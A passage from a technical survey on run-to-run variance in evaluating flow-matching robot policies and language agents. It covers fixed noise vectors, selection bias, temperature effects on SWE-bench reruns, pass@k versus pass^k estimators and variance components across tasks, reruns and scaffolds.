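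Even a precise score can be hard to interpret without several seeds. Yu and colleagues tested four weights, from 0.4 to 0.7, for one training objective. Success on the long tasks of the original LIBERO was 90.0%, 97.0%, 94.0% and 93.8%, over 500 rollouts each. The first two scores differ by more than four standard errors, so sampling luck is not a credible explanation for the gap. But with only one score per setting, the gap could come from either the weight or the training run.

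### Where binomial theory fits and where drift breaks it

The binomial formula treats rollouts as independent coin flips. The next table shows the variance between repeat scores of unchanged policies, divided by the variance this formula predicts. The probabilities are approximate.

| Policy and test | Repeat scores | Variance ratio | Chance of a ratio this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ball in basket | Five pairs of ten rollouts | 1.4 | 21% |
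| Diffusion Policy, ball in basket | Repeated tests of ten rollouts | 2.2 | 7% |
| π0.5, stacking blocks | 26, 23 and 35 of 64 | 2.5 | 8% |
| π0.5, butter box | 14 and 8 of 16 | 5.2 | 2% |
| SmolVLA, first checkpoint | 127, 132, 118 and 115 of 210 | 1.2 | 30% |
| SmolVLA, second checkpoint | 116, 115, 122 and 118 of 210 | 0.2 | 91% |
| SmolVLA, degraded checkpoint | Three tests of 210 rollouts | 3.9 | 2% |
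| π0.5, hammer | Eleven rounds of 324 rollouts | 2.7 | 1% |

If sampling were the only source of noise, the ratio would average slightly below 1 (about 0.8 on the hammer task), because repeat tests on the same starts exclude differences in difficulty. Seven of the eight observed ratios are above 1, but most could be due to chance. The two results at 2% are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers reran the butter task after an unusually high first score, and the degraded SmolVLA checkpoint had the largest spread of twelve sets.

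Only the hammer task's results clearly depart from coin-flip theory, and that test also had the most rounds and the most rollouts per round. Coin-flip theory is therefore a good first approximation for a small test, where sampling noise hides moderate drift. It becomes less reliable as the number of rollouts grows, because the calculated error bar shrinks while the drift stays the same.

Suppose a team tests two equally good policies on the hammer task, with 324 rollouts each from the same starts, but in different rounds. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points under the assumptions of McNemar's test. If drift is as large as it appears to be from the eleven rounds, the true standard error is about 6.5 points, and the test would give a significant result nearly 30% of the time instead of 5%. If the team alternates the two policies within one round, any drift that affects both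 equally cancels, and the same 648 rollouts give the team about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten points.

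## Experiments that fix or replace a policy's sampling noise

Sampling noise makes scores less certain, so evaluators have a good reason to remove it. If a policy's only randomness is its starting vector, using the same vector at every decision makes the policy deterministic. But the vector also affects the action, and several experiments from 2026 found that holding it constant can greatly change a policy's success rate.

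### The search for a golden ticket

In work from March 2026, Patil and colleagues used this effect to improve policies without retraining them. They looked for a golden ticket, a constant vector with which a frozen policy succeeds more often than it does with fresh noise. The simplest search has four steps:

1. Draw candidate vectors from the usual Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the policy with each candidate from the same set of starts, using that vector at every decision.
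3. Keep the candidate with the highest average reward.
4. Compare it with ordinary sampling on starts that played no part in the search.

A second version, the cross-entropy method, works in rounds. After each round, it moves the Gaussian towards the best candidates, narrows it, and draws new candidates from it.

| Task | Search | Fresh noise | Best constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can (simulated) | 5,000 vectors, 100 starts each | 42.8% | 95.0% |
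| Square (simulated) | 5,000 vectors, 100 starts each | 52.2% | 42.6% |
| Threading (simulated) | 500 vectors, 50 starts each | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Picking up a cube (real) | 6 vectors, 25 starts each | 80% | 98% |
| Assembling a piston (real) | 22 vectors, 61 rollouts in all | 60% | 88% |
| Picking up a banana (real) | 10 vectors, 5 starts each | 50% | 68% |

Across 51 combinations of task and policy, the best noise vector beat fresh noise in 46, lost in two (Square and Threading), and tied in three where the policy already succeeded every time. Some of the real-robot gains are uncertain. If both versions of the banana task had 50 rollouts, successes rose from 25 to 34, which is not statistically significant on its own.

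On a simulated cube-picking task, 400 constant noise vectors had success rates from about 5% to nearly 100%, each measured over 50 starts. Each rate has a standard error of at most seven percentage points, so most of that spread reflects real differences between the vectors. On the physical robot, the search that found the vector with a 98% success rate also found one that succeeded in only 2 of 50 rollouts.

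A noise vector that works well on one task often fails on another. With one vector, SmolVLA succeeded in every rollout of the first task in a LIBERO suite, but in 2%, 0% and 0% of rollouts on the next three. The vector with the best average over that suite's ten tasks had a 79.0% success rate, compared with 81.6% for fresh noise.

### Why a constant vector has a lasting effect

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*. They combined 64 noise vectors with 120 sets of observations and instructions in π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each vector tended to push the actions in a similar direction whatever the scene. That direction closely matched the vector's average over the time steps of an action chunk, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions) of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87 in the three models, respectively.

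Their derivation assumes that suitable actions for a given observation follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ across the $H$ steps of a chunk. An ideal flow-matching policy then turns noise $\varepsilon$ into

$$\mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon.$$

If the steps vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average action shifts by $\sigma\bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average noise over the chunk's $H$ steps, typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in size. If the steps all vary together, the shift is $\sqrt{H}$ times larger, so the whole chunk moves by about $\sigma$. Smooth robot movements are closer to the second case.

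A constant noise vector shifts every action chunk in the same direction, whereas the shifts from fresh noise vary between chunks and partly cancel. A consistent shift could help a policy that usually stops short of an object and harm one that already reaches too far, though Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation on golden tickets.

### The best of many vectors looks better than it is

The winning score in a search is biased upwards, for the same reason as the score of the best of ten checkpoints. For one LIBERO suite, Patil and colleagues tried 1,416 vectors from five starts each. If every vector had a true success rate of 80%, about a third of them ($0.8^5 = 33\%$), or some 460, would succeed from all five starts. Whichever vector the search picked would average 80% on new starts.

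Fresh starts remove this bias as long as they are not also used to choose the winner. Patil and colleagues ran three separate searches per task on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, and reported the best held-out score from each, over 300 rollouts. Picking the best score brings some bias back. If ten vectors each had a true success rate of 80%, the highest of their scores would average about 84%.

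The larger problem is that searches find different vectors. The last column below comes from the paper's overall comparison.

| Task | Fresh noise | Three searches | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 65% | 99.0%, 98.7%, 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 72% | 78.7%, 51.3%, 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Putting a spoon on a towel | 82% | 77.3%, 72.3%, 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Putting an eggplant in a sink | 21% | 67.7%, 64.0%, 76.3% | 100.0% |

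Across all seven SimplerEnv tasks, the best reported vectors improved success by 30 points, while the three searches improved it by 20 points on average. A team that runs one search should expect a gain closer to 20 points, and on the carrot and spoon tasks it could easily do worse than with fresh noise.

A clean test needs three separate sets of starts: one to search for a noise vector, one to choose among the finalists and one to test the winner once. The result applies only to that vector. A claim about the search method requires several searches, just as a claim about a training recipe requires several training seeds.

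### Fixed noise in an ordinary evaluation

Evaluators can also fix the noise by accident. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compares methods for storing robot models in fewer bits, and reports that the same uncompressed π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on one inference engine (the software that runs the network) than on another. The lower-scoring engine reused a single noise vector on every call.

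To test whether this mattered, they fixed the noise in their own engine too. On 2,016 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scored 86.6% with fresh noise and 84.8% with fixed noise. They suggest that an uncertain policy can repeat an unsuccessful action when the noise is fixed, but may try a different one when the noise is fresh.

Suppose, for example, that a robot has time for five grasps, each with a 50% chance of success, and that a miss leaves the scene unchanged. With fresh noise for each grasp, it succeeds in $1-0.5^5 \approx 97\%$ of rollouts. With constant noise, it repeats its first grasp, so it always succeeds with half of the noise vectors and always fails with the rest, for an average success rate of 50%.

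Constant noise can also help. If a policy must choose the same side of an obstacle in two successive decisions, and each noise draw picks a side at random, fresh noise succeeds half the time. Constant noise always succeeds if the same vector leads to the same side both times. Patil and colleagues found that only 2.5% of 200 random constant vectors beat fresh noise on the Can task, but more than half did for π0 on one LIBERO task.

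The evidence from LoopQ is weak. The 1.8-point drop was significant in a single McNemar test, but not after a Holm correction for multiple tests. Holm's method requires the smallest of $m$ p-values to be below 5% divided by $m$, the next below 5% divided by $m-1$, and so on. The largest drops came with altered cameras (75.3% to 70.8%) and altered robot positions (77.8% to 74.0%), where π0.5 was weakest. This fits the idea of a stuck policy, but neither drop was significant, and success rose by two points with reworded instructions.

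The comparison also included only one fixed-noise run. Since results vary so much between constant vectors, the lower score may be due more to an unlucky vector than to a general harmful effect of repeating noise. Testing several vectors on the same tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

An evaluator who fixes the vector to reduce variance may therefore measure a different policy from the one that will be deployed. Even the average over many constant vectors need not equal the success rate with fresh noise, as the grasping example shows. Seeding the generator once per rollout avoids this problem because it makes the rollout repeatable but still gives each decision a new draw. Resetting the generator to the same seed before every decision has the same effect as using a constant vector.

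In some models, a particular source of noise matters little. In *De-Diffusing WAMs*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied LingBot-VA, which generates a video of the future and then derives actions from it. On one simulated benchmark, resampling the video noise accounted for 6.6% of the variance among predicted videos but only 0.03% among actions. Reusing one video-noise sample throughout an episode did not systematically lower the success rate. LingBot-VA also samples noise for its actions, and these results don't cover that noise.

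### Shrinking or removing the noise

No equivalent of setting a language model's temperature to 0 is safe for every robot policy. *LoRN* (2026) multiplied the starting noise of four frozen policies by a constant. DreamZero-14B kept its success rate with any constant from 0.1 to 1.2, while Cosmos3-Edge failed when the constant was below 0.95 or above 1.05.

The narrow range is less surprising because Gaussian vectors in high dimensions all have almost the same length. Cosmos3-Edge's video noise contains 506,880 numbers, so its length averages about $\sqrt{506{,}880} \approx 712$, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Changing the length by 5% moves it about 50 standard deviations from the mean.

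Noise vectors found by optimization can be just as unusual. In an example from *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), all 64 ordinary draws left π0.5 about 6 cm from its target, but an optimized vector reached the target. The optimized vectors had a median length of 37.7, compared with 17.9 for ordinary noise. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce such a vector, so success with one is evidence that the network can succeed but doesn't show how often the policy will.

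Noise can be useful when a robot gets several attempts. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) tested a noise-free policy that predicts actions directly from 100 starting states. The policy succeeded in 81.0% of single attempts, against 76.3% for a flow-matching policy. In a deterministic simulator, it would fail from the same 19 states every time. Adding modest noise to its actions lowered its single-attempt success rate to between 76% and 79%, but it then succeeded at least once in eight attempts from every starting state, as the flow-matching policy did.

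### Fewer sampling steps, less variance

The number of sampling steps also affects the average score and its variance. *CriticHack* found that one checkpoint performed differently with five-step and 100-step samplers, so it compares policies only under the same sampler. When Zheng and colleagues cut each part of LingBot-VA to two steps, success on one benchmark fell from 91.6% to 87.4%. With one step each, it fell to 57.6%.

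In *Fewer Steps, Better Plans*, Chen, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) found that fewer steps helped when planning with navigation world models, which use flow matching to predict what a robot would see if it followed a given path. The planner tries 120 candidate paths, scores each by how closely its predicted final view matches the goal, and averages the three best. Each score depends on one random prediction, so the planner tends to pick paths whose predictions were lucky. This is the same selection bias as in the golden-ticket search, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse.

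Chen and colleagues scored the same paths again with new noise. With 49 steps per predicted frame, the chosen paths' scores worsened by 1.22 times the standard deviation of the real differences between paths. With two steps, they worsened by 0.39 times that standard deviation, and the correlation between two independent scorings rose from 0.52 to 0.81.

The network learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ minus the true outcome $z$. With a single step, it starts from pure noise, which contains no information about $z$, so its best prediction is $\varepsilon - E[z]$, where $E[z]$ is the average outcome given the current view and path. Subtracting this prediction from $\varepsilon$ leaves $E[z]$, which does not depend on the noise. In a simple Gaussian model, two steps keep 0.7% of the original variance and four steps keep 4.9%.

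The next table gives the distance between the planned and recorded paths for the smallest version of the model, in units of about 25 cm. Each value is the average over three evaluation seeds on 500 test cases.

| Steps per frame | RECON (off-road) | SACSoN (indoors) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1.37 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2.75 |
| 2, averaged over two draws | 1.24 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.81 |

Using one step gives the most consistent rankings, but it also changes the rankings, and planning gets worse on sharp indoor turns. Two integration methods with higher accuracy, using as many network evaluations as four ordinary steps, brought the variance back and lost the benefit. Giving all candidates the same starting noise also did not help at 49 steps, apparently because the predictions diverge over so many evaluations.

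These gains are small, about 2 to 5 cm. Retraining the standard model with a second seed shifted its error by up to 0.09 units, roughly as much as cutting the number of steps from 49 to four did. No robot drove the planned paths, and on a third dataset a straight-line path outperformed every planner. The evidence that fewer steps reduce selection bias is much stronger than the evidence that they improve navigation.

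### Replacing the Gaussian distribution

Flow matching can start from any distribution, so a policy could start from one closer to the right actions than Gaussian noise is. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning large behavior models with the Gaussian and with six alternatives, including partly denoised actions from the original policy and averages of similar demonstrated actions. The study used more than 100,000 simulated rollouts and 1,250 on real robots.

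For a model trained from scratch, starting from the original policy's actions rather than Gaussian noise raised success from about 18% to 28%, with 1,000 rollouts for each starting distribution. The advantage disappeared with a fine-tuned pretrained model, even though the actions were still three times as close to the target as Gaussian noise. With π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, the same replacement performed worse than Gaussian noise.

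A real-robot experiment compared five distributions on five tasks, with 250 rollouts each. The operator did not know which distribution was in use, and the distributions took turns at each start. Three alternatives were statistically indistinguishable from the Gaussian, and the fourth was worse.

This null result is stronger evidence against large gains than against small ones. With 250 rollouts on each side and success rates near 40%, a comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 12 percentage points or more. The main simulated comparison used 1,600 rollouts per distribution, which lowers that threshold to about five points. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises both thresholds.

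One alternative did help when the policy was trained on only 5% of the demonstrations, about 10 to 20 per task. Adding noise to the policy's internal representation of the scene before generating the starting actions raised success from 18.9% to 25.9%. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so rollout noise can't explain it, but the test doesn't account for training luck, which can be large with so few demonstrations.

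With golden tickets, the choice of starting vector can matter a great deal because the frozen policy's weights cannot adapt to it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, lets the network adjust. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, policies with different starting distributions predicted similar actions, although their internal representations differed. Lowering the learning rate of the part that processes observations had a much larger effect than changing the starting distribution, cutting simulated success from 56–59% to 41–43%.

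### Varying one source of training randomness at a time

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, separated the effects of initial weights, data order and training noise in a flow-matching image generator. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

Researchers first trained the same generator with 25 seeds and scored each copy with ten sampling seeds. FID averaged 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between trained copies but only 0.137 between repeated samples from one copy. They then varied one source of randomness at a time while holding the others fixed.

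| What differed between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Only uncontrolled hardware effects | 0.047 |

The variances from training noise, initial weights and data order add up to 0.248, but the variance with everything random was only 0.192. Interactions can produce such a gap. Suppose a score depends on initial weights $i$ and data order $j$:

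$$\text{score}_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

The term $c_{ij}$ is large if some initial weights do well only with some data orders. Varying the weights alone gives an average variance of $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2$, and varying the order alone gives $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$. Both include $\sigma_c^2$, which appears only once in the total variance. Fixing one source can therefore reduce the total variance by less than the variance measured when only that source varies.

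Chance could also explain the gap. A variance estimated from 25 runs has a standard error of nearly 30% of its value, so the excess of 0.056 is less than one standard error. An experiment to measure the interaction would combine several sets of initial weights with several data orders, so that the result would not depend on one fixed choice of each.

The hardware control is more decisive. Across 24 runs with all seeds fixed, rounding differences typically changed the weights by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but FID barely changed. The seed effect persisted with larger models and longer training, with between-seed standard deviations of about 0.7% to 2.1% of the average FID.

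The same design would work for a flow-matching robot policy, but these numbers would not apply. Dufour and colleagues studied one family of image generators on one dataset, and an error in one generated image does not affect the next. FID also averages over 50,000 images, which makes sampling noise small compared with the variation between training seeds. In a robot test with 20 rollouts, sampling noise could hide a substantial difference between seeds.

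## Repeated runs of language agents

Coding agents are easier to rerun than robots because software can restore a code repository exactly and unit tests can grade the result. In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues reported 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They tested three models in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems.

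The two temperatures were 0 and the setting that the model's developers suggest, which was between 0.2 and 1.0. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percent.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
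| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs. It is typically about three standard deviations for ten runs and about 1.7 for three, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an unchanged agent will beat its previous score by two points or more about one time in six.

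If luck were independent on each task, it would produce spreads of about this size. With five attempts at each task, Devstral-2 in nano-agent would have mixed results on 27.1% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation between runs of 1.0 to 1.2 points. The observed value was 1.1. These runs show no sign of the drift between rounds that Sheng and colleagues found on their hammer task, but ten runs would reveal only a large drift.

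### Why temperature 0 leaves the spread in place

Runs also diverge at temperature 0 because of the rounding differences described earlier. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, two runs of the same task first differed at a median of token 9 at the suggested temperature and token 32 at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually split within the first 1% of the rollout. After that, the model reads different text in each run at every step. Delaying the split by a few dozen tokens therefore still leaves nearly the whole rollout for the two runs to drift towards different outcomes.

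They also point out that the standard deviation never fell at temperature 0. It rose in four of the six cases, and the average change over all six was a 24% increase. But a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, and a 95% interval for the average change runs from roughly a 7% decrease to a 64% increase. The data rule out the large reduction in noise that an evaluator would hope for, but they don't establish that temperature 0 adds noise.

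Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym gained the most from repeated attempts, even though it ran at temperature 0. It solved 35.4% of tasks in a single attempt, but about 60% at least once in five attempts.

### A clear difference and an unresolved one

Lowering the temperature can change the average score as well. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With ten runs each and standard deviations of 1.0, the standard error of the difference is

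$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2 + 1.0^2}{10}} \approx 0.45$$

points, so the 11-point gap is about 25 standard errors wide. Luck in the runs can't explain it, and the other scaffold shows a drop of 15 points. Anyone who evaluates this model at temperature 0 to make the result more repeatable is measuring a much weaker agent than the one its developers recommend, and the result is no more repeatable.

Devstral-2 in the same scaffold scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. The difference has a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% interval from about −1.0 to +1.6. Temperature may have no effect on this agent, or an effect of about a point in either direction. The temperature also fell by only 0.2 in this comparison, instead of 1.0.

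Qwen3-32B's score in R2E-Gym dropped from 23.9% to 22.3%, with a p-value of about 0.04. The drop would be significant on its own, but not after correcting for the six temperature comparisons in the table.

To plan the number of runs, Bjarnason and colleagues apply the standard power formula to whole runs. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 rollouts per agent. Their table lists cases where a single run is enough, such as a ten-point improvement. A single run is enough only if someone has already measured the standard deviation, because one run per agent can't be used to estimate it. The calculation applies only to these 500 tasks.

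### Counting any success or only unbroken success

Very different agents can have the same average success rate of 34.4%. Two measures help distinguish them: pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed.

Suppose an evaluator has run a task $m$ times, with $c$ successes and $f$ failures. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs. In $\binom{f}{k}$ of them every run failed, and in $\binom{c}{k}$ every run succeeded. The task therefore contributes

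$$1 - \binom{f}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \ \text{ to pass@}k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \ \text{ to pass\textasciicircum}k.$$

The estimate for the whole benchmark is the average of these contributions over its tasks.

For example, a task with four successes in ten runs has 252 possible sets of five runs. Six of these sets contain only failures, so the task contributes $1 - 6/252 = 97.6\%$ to pass@5. With only four successes, no set can consist entirely of successes, so the task contributes 0 to pass^5.

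The simpler method of computing $1 - 0.6^5 = 92.2\%$ and $0.4^5 = 1.0\%$ from the observed rate of 40% is biased, because raising a noisy estimate to a power does not give the right answer on average. The counting method is unbiased because any five of the ten runs are a set of five attempts. The chance that all five succeed is exactly $p^5$, and averaging over many such sets keeps that expected value.

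The bias can be large. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested twelve voice agents five times on each of 213 simulated phone calls, such as a request to rebook a flight. It estimates pass^5 by raising each call's observed pass rate to the fifth power. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a call, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but this method gives 11.0% on average. The paper reports that pass@5 exceeded pass^5 by a median of 44 percentage points on accuracy, and an unbiased estimate would probably widen that gap.

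DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym is the agent with the 34.4% average. The table compares its results with two imaginary agents that have the same average.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Has the same chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

Out of 500 tasks, this agent would solve about 78 in all five attempts, 187 in only some attempts, and 235 in none. A leaderboard that lists only the first column would give all three agents the same rank.

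Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Pass@k rises and pass^k falls as $k$ grows, so the two figures mean little unless $k$ is stated. A user benefits from a high pass@5 only if they can recognise the successful attempt. In the benchmark, hidden unit tests identify it, but a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

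### When the inconsistency is the finding

Most comparisons treat variation between runs as noise to average away, but some uses require measuring it. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs to know how often the same request leads to different outcomes. Averages can also hide rare harmful actions. An agent that deletes the wrong file in 1% of rollouts can still have an excellent average score, but it has a 63% chance of deleting the wrong file at least once in 100 rollouts.

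Answering such questions requires running each task more than once. With one run per task, an evaluator can estimate the average success rate from enough tasks but cannot estimate pass^k, because the three agents in the table above would all produce the same data.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues studied how consistently agents finish long scientific tasks. In each task, the agent had to choose a published specialist model, get it running and submit predictions within 5, 10 or 20 minutes. One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the time limit, the size of the language model, the amount of information in the instructions, whether the agent reasoned in writing and whether it was asked to check its answer. This gave 432 configurations per task, and they ran each five times.

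In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on astronomy questions to 72% on predicting the folded structure of RNA. These shares depend on the number of repeats, because a sixth run can turn a consistent configuration into a mixed one but never the reverse. The formula for mixed results in five attempts gives a measure that does not depend on the number of repeats. On the RNA task, differences between runs of the same configuration account for 61% to 81% of the variance in whether the agent finishes.

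A deadline turns small differences in speed into the difference between a score and no score, much as a narrow grasp turns small differences in a robot's motion into success or failure. Deadlines also make average scores harder to interpret, because Wiedmann and colleagues average over finished runs only. For the small and medium language models, a longer time limit raised the share of runs that finished but lowered their average score. Part of this drop could come from weak runs that would have timed out under a shorter limit and left no score. The pattern largely remained when they compared only configurations that finished under every time limit, so selection is probably not the whole explanation. They report the completion rate beside the score, which lets readers see whether the share of finished runs changed too.

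How much an agent's results vary between runs also depends on its instructions. With a full recipe for the redshift task, every finished run reproduced the specialist model's published-style reference score, whatever the time limit. Without any extra information, about nine in ten finished runs failed to clearly beat a trivial guess. An evaluator who tested only with the recipe would conclude that the agent is almost perfectly repeatable.

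Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores on the three tasks where the specialist model is useful, and reruns explained 54%. The average of $n$ runs then has a reliability of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = 0.46,$$

which reaches the conventional threshold of 0.8 at about five runs. This is the basis for the paper's advice to run each configuration five times. But the figure applies to ranking configurations that differ as much as these do, from no information to a full recipe. On the astronomy questions, where nearly every agent relied on the same specialist model and scores hardly differed, the same calculation gives 54 runs. Two versions of a prompt that differ by a sentence are more like this second case.

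### Measured variance components

Mustahsan and colleagues ran web-search agents repeatedly on the same questions, mostly 64 times per question, to separate the variance between questions from the variance between reruns. They used GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tools and have three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between questions. Their figures also give the within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$, and two runs of the same question disagree with probability $2\sigma_w^2$.

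| Questions | Intraclass correlation, GPT-4o | Intraclass correlation, GPT-5 | Two runs disagree, GPT-4o | Two runs disagree, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 16% | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 12% | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 9% | 19% |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.50 | 13% | 18% |

On the hardest level, GPT-5's runs disagreed with each other about twice as often as GPT-4o's did, although the paper presents the rise in correlation from 0.30 to 0.63 as a large gain in consistency. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly, so most of its runs agreed because they all failed. The correlation rose for GPT-5 because the gap between easy and hard questions grew even more than the disagreement between runs. The rate of disagreement, alongside the accuracy, is a better guide to whether an agent will repeat its result.

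The estimated correlation also fell as the researchers added runs, from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o on level 3. They recommend 8 to 32 runs per question so that the estimate can stabilize. Most of the decline can be corrected more simply, because it arises from their estimate of the variance between questions, which still includes $\sigma_w^2/T$ of noise from the $T$ runs. Based on their results at 64 runs, this noise would produce an estimated correlation of about 0.48 with two runs, 0.40 with four and 0.35 with eight, close to the reported 0.43, 0.38 and 0.34. Subtracting the noise, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* does, would remove the bias even with few runs, though a small sample would still give an imprecise estimate.

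*EVA-Bench* found that scores varied more between repeated calls than between scenarios. For several voice agents, Bogavelli and colleagues divided the variance of each score into differences between scenarios, between repeated calls, and between repeated gradings of the same call by a language model.

| Source | Scores that a language model grades | Scores that fixed rules compute |
|---|---|---|
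| Repeated calls | 40–80% | 53–100% |
| Regrading | 6–38% | None |

Scenarios accounted for 0% to 47% of the variance across both kinds of score. The researchers attribute the variation between calls to the agents' own behaviour, but some of it probably comes from the simulated caller, a second language model that also speaks differently each time. In a check on four systems, the researchers discarded and repeated 12% of calls because the simulated caller had made a mistake. Smaller departures from the script would remain in the data and count as variation between repeated calls.

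It is hard to measure how much noise the grader adds from only a few repeats. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, ran each of two agents in full three times, and their success rates had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. Regrading fixed recordings three times gave 1.0 and 0.8 points for agents built on the same two models. A full rerun includes new grading, so its true spread should be at least as large as the grader's if the settings match. For the second model the measured spread was smaller, which shows how imprecise standard deviations from three runs are. The grader might contribute most of the noise or only a small part. Since regrading a recording takes far less computing than a new rollout, an evaluator can grade each recording several times and average the results.

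### More tasks, more repeats or more scaffolds

These studies' recommendations seem to conflict mostly because they support different claims. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks over more repeats, Bogavelli and colleagues emphasise repeats, and Hardy and colleagues argue that more tasks won't always fix a leaderboard.

By the variance formula given earlier, an average score for tasks of a certain kind is more precise if rollouts are spent on new tasks than on repeats, even when most of the variance comes from differences between reruns of the same task. Suppose these differences account for 80% of the variance of a single rollout, as in the more extreme cases in *EVA-Bench*, and the average success rate is 50%. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for five repeats of 200 tasks and 1.6 for one rollout on each of 1,000 tasks. If differences between tasks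 account for 80% of the variance instead, the standard errors are 3.2 and 1.6 points.

Repeated runs are the right choice when new tasks are hard to create or unavailable, or when the claim is about consistency. Both reasons apply to *EVA-Bench*. Each scenario needs a database, a verified correct ending and a caller with a detailed goal, and one of the benchmark's main results is the gap between occasional and reliable success.

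The mix of tasks also affects how much of the variance comes from differences between tasks. GAIA and FRAMES contain questions that an agent nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always gets wrong, so their questions differ widely. The *EVA-Bench* analysis covers one model within one domain, such as airline calls, where scenarios are more alike. The same agent could easily have a high share of task variance on GAIA or FRAMES and a low share on EVA-Bench.

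Hardy and colleagues ask whether a ranking of language models would hold under a different scaffold, and their data contain too few repeated rollouts to compare tasks against repeats. The coding results above show why the scaffold matters. In nano-agent, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points, but in R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview was trained, the lead is 0.5 points and not significant. The scaffolds also allow different numbers of tool calls, 500 and 100. More rollouts or more software problems would make the estimate of each gap more precise, but wouldn't show which gap describes the difference between the models.

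Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that rankings of complete systems have a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models range from 0.15 to 0.84. The lowest value, 0.148, is for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. This implies that the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, after averaging over the scaffolds, is about 5.5 times the variance between models. A reliability of 0.75 would require roughly 17 times as many scaffolds.

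These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks were run with only two scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for the agreement between model rankings under two scaffolds runs from almost 0 to 0.58. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because adding tasks can't average out the effect of the scaffold when the data include only two.

Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks makes a ranking of models across many kinds of work more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 with all nine benchmarks and 0.44 with only one. They estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give 0.71 at a total cost of \$8,144, whereas the full set of tests costs more than \$47,000.

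### Noise floors for coding agents

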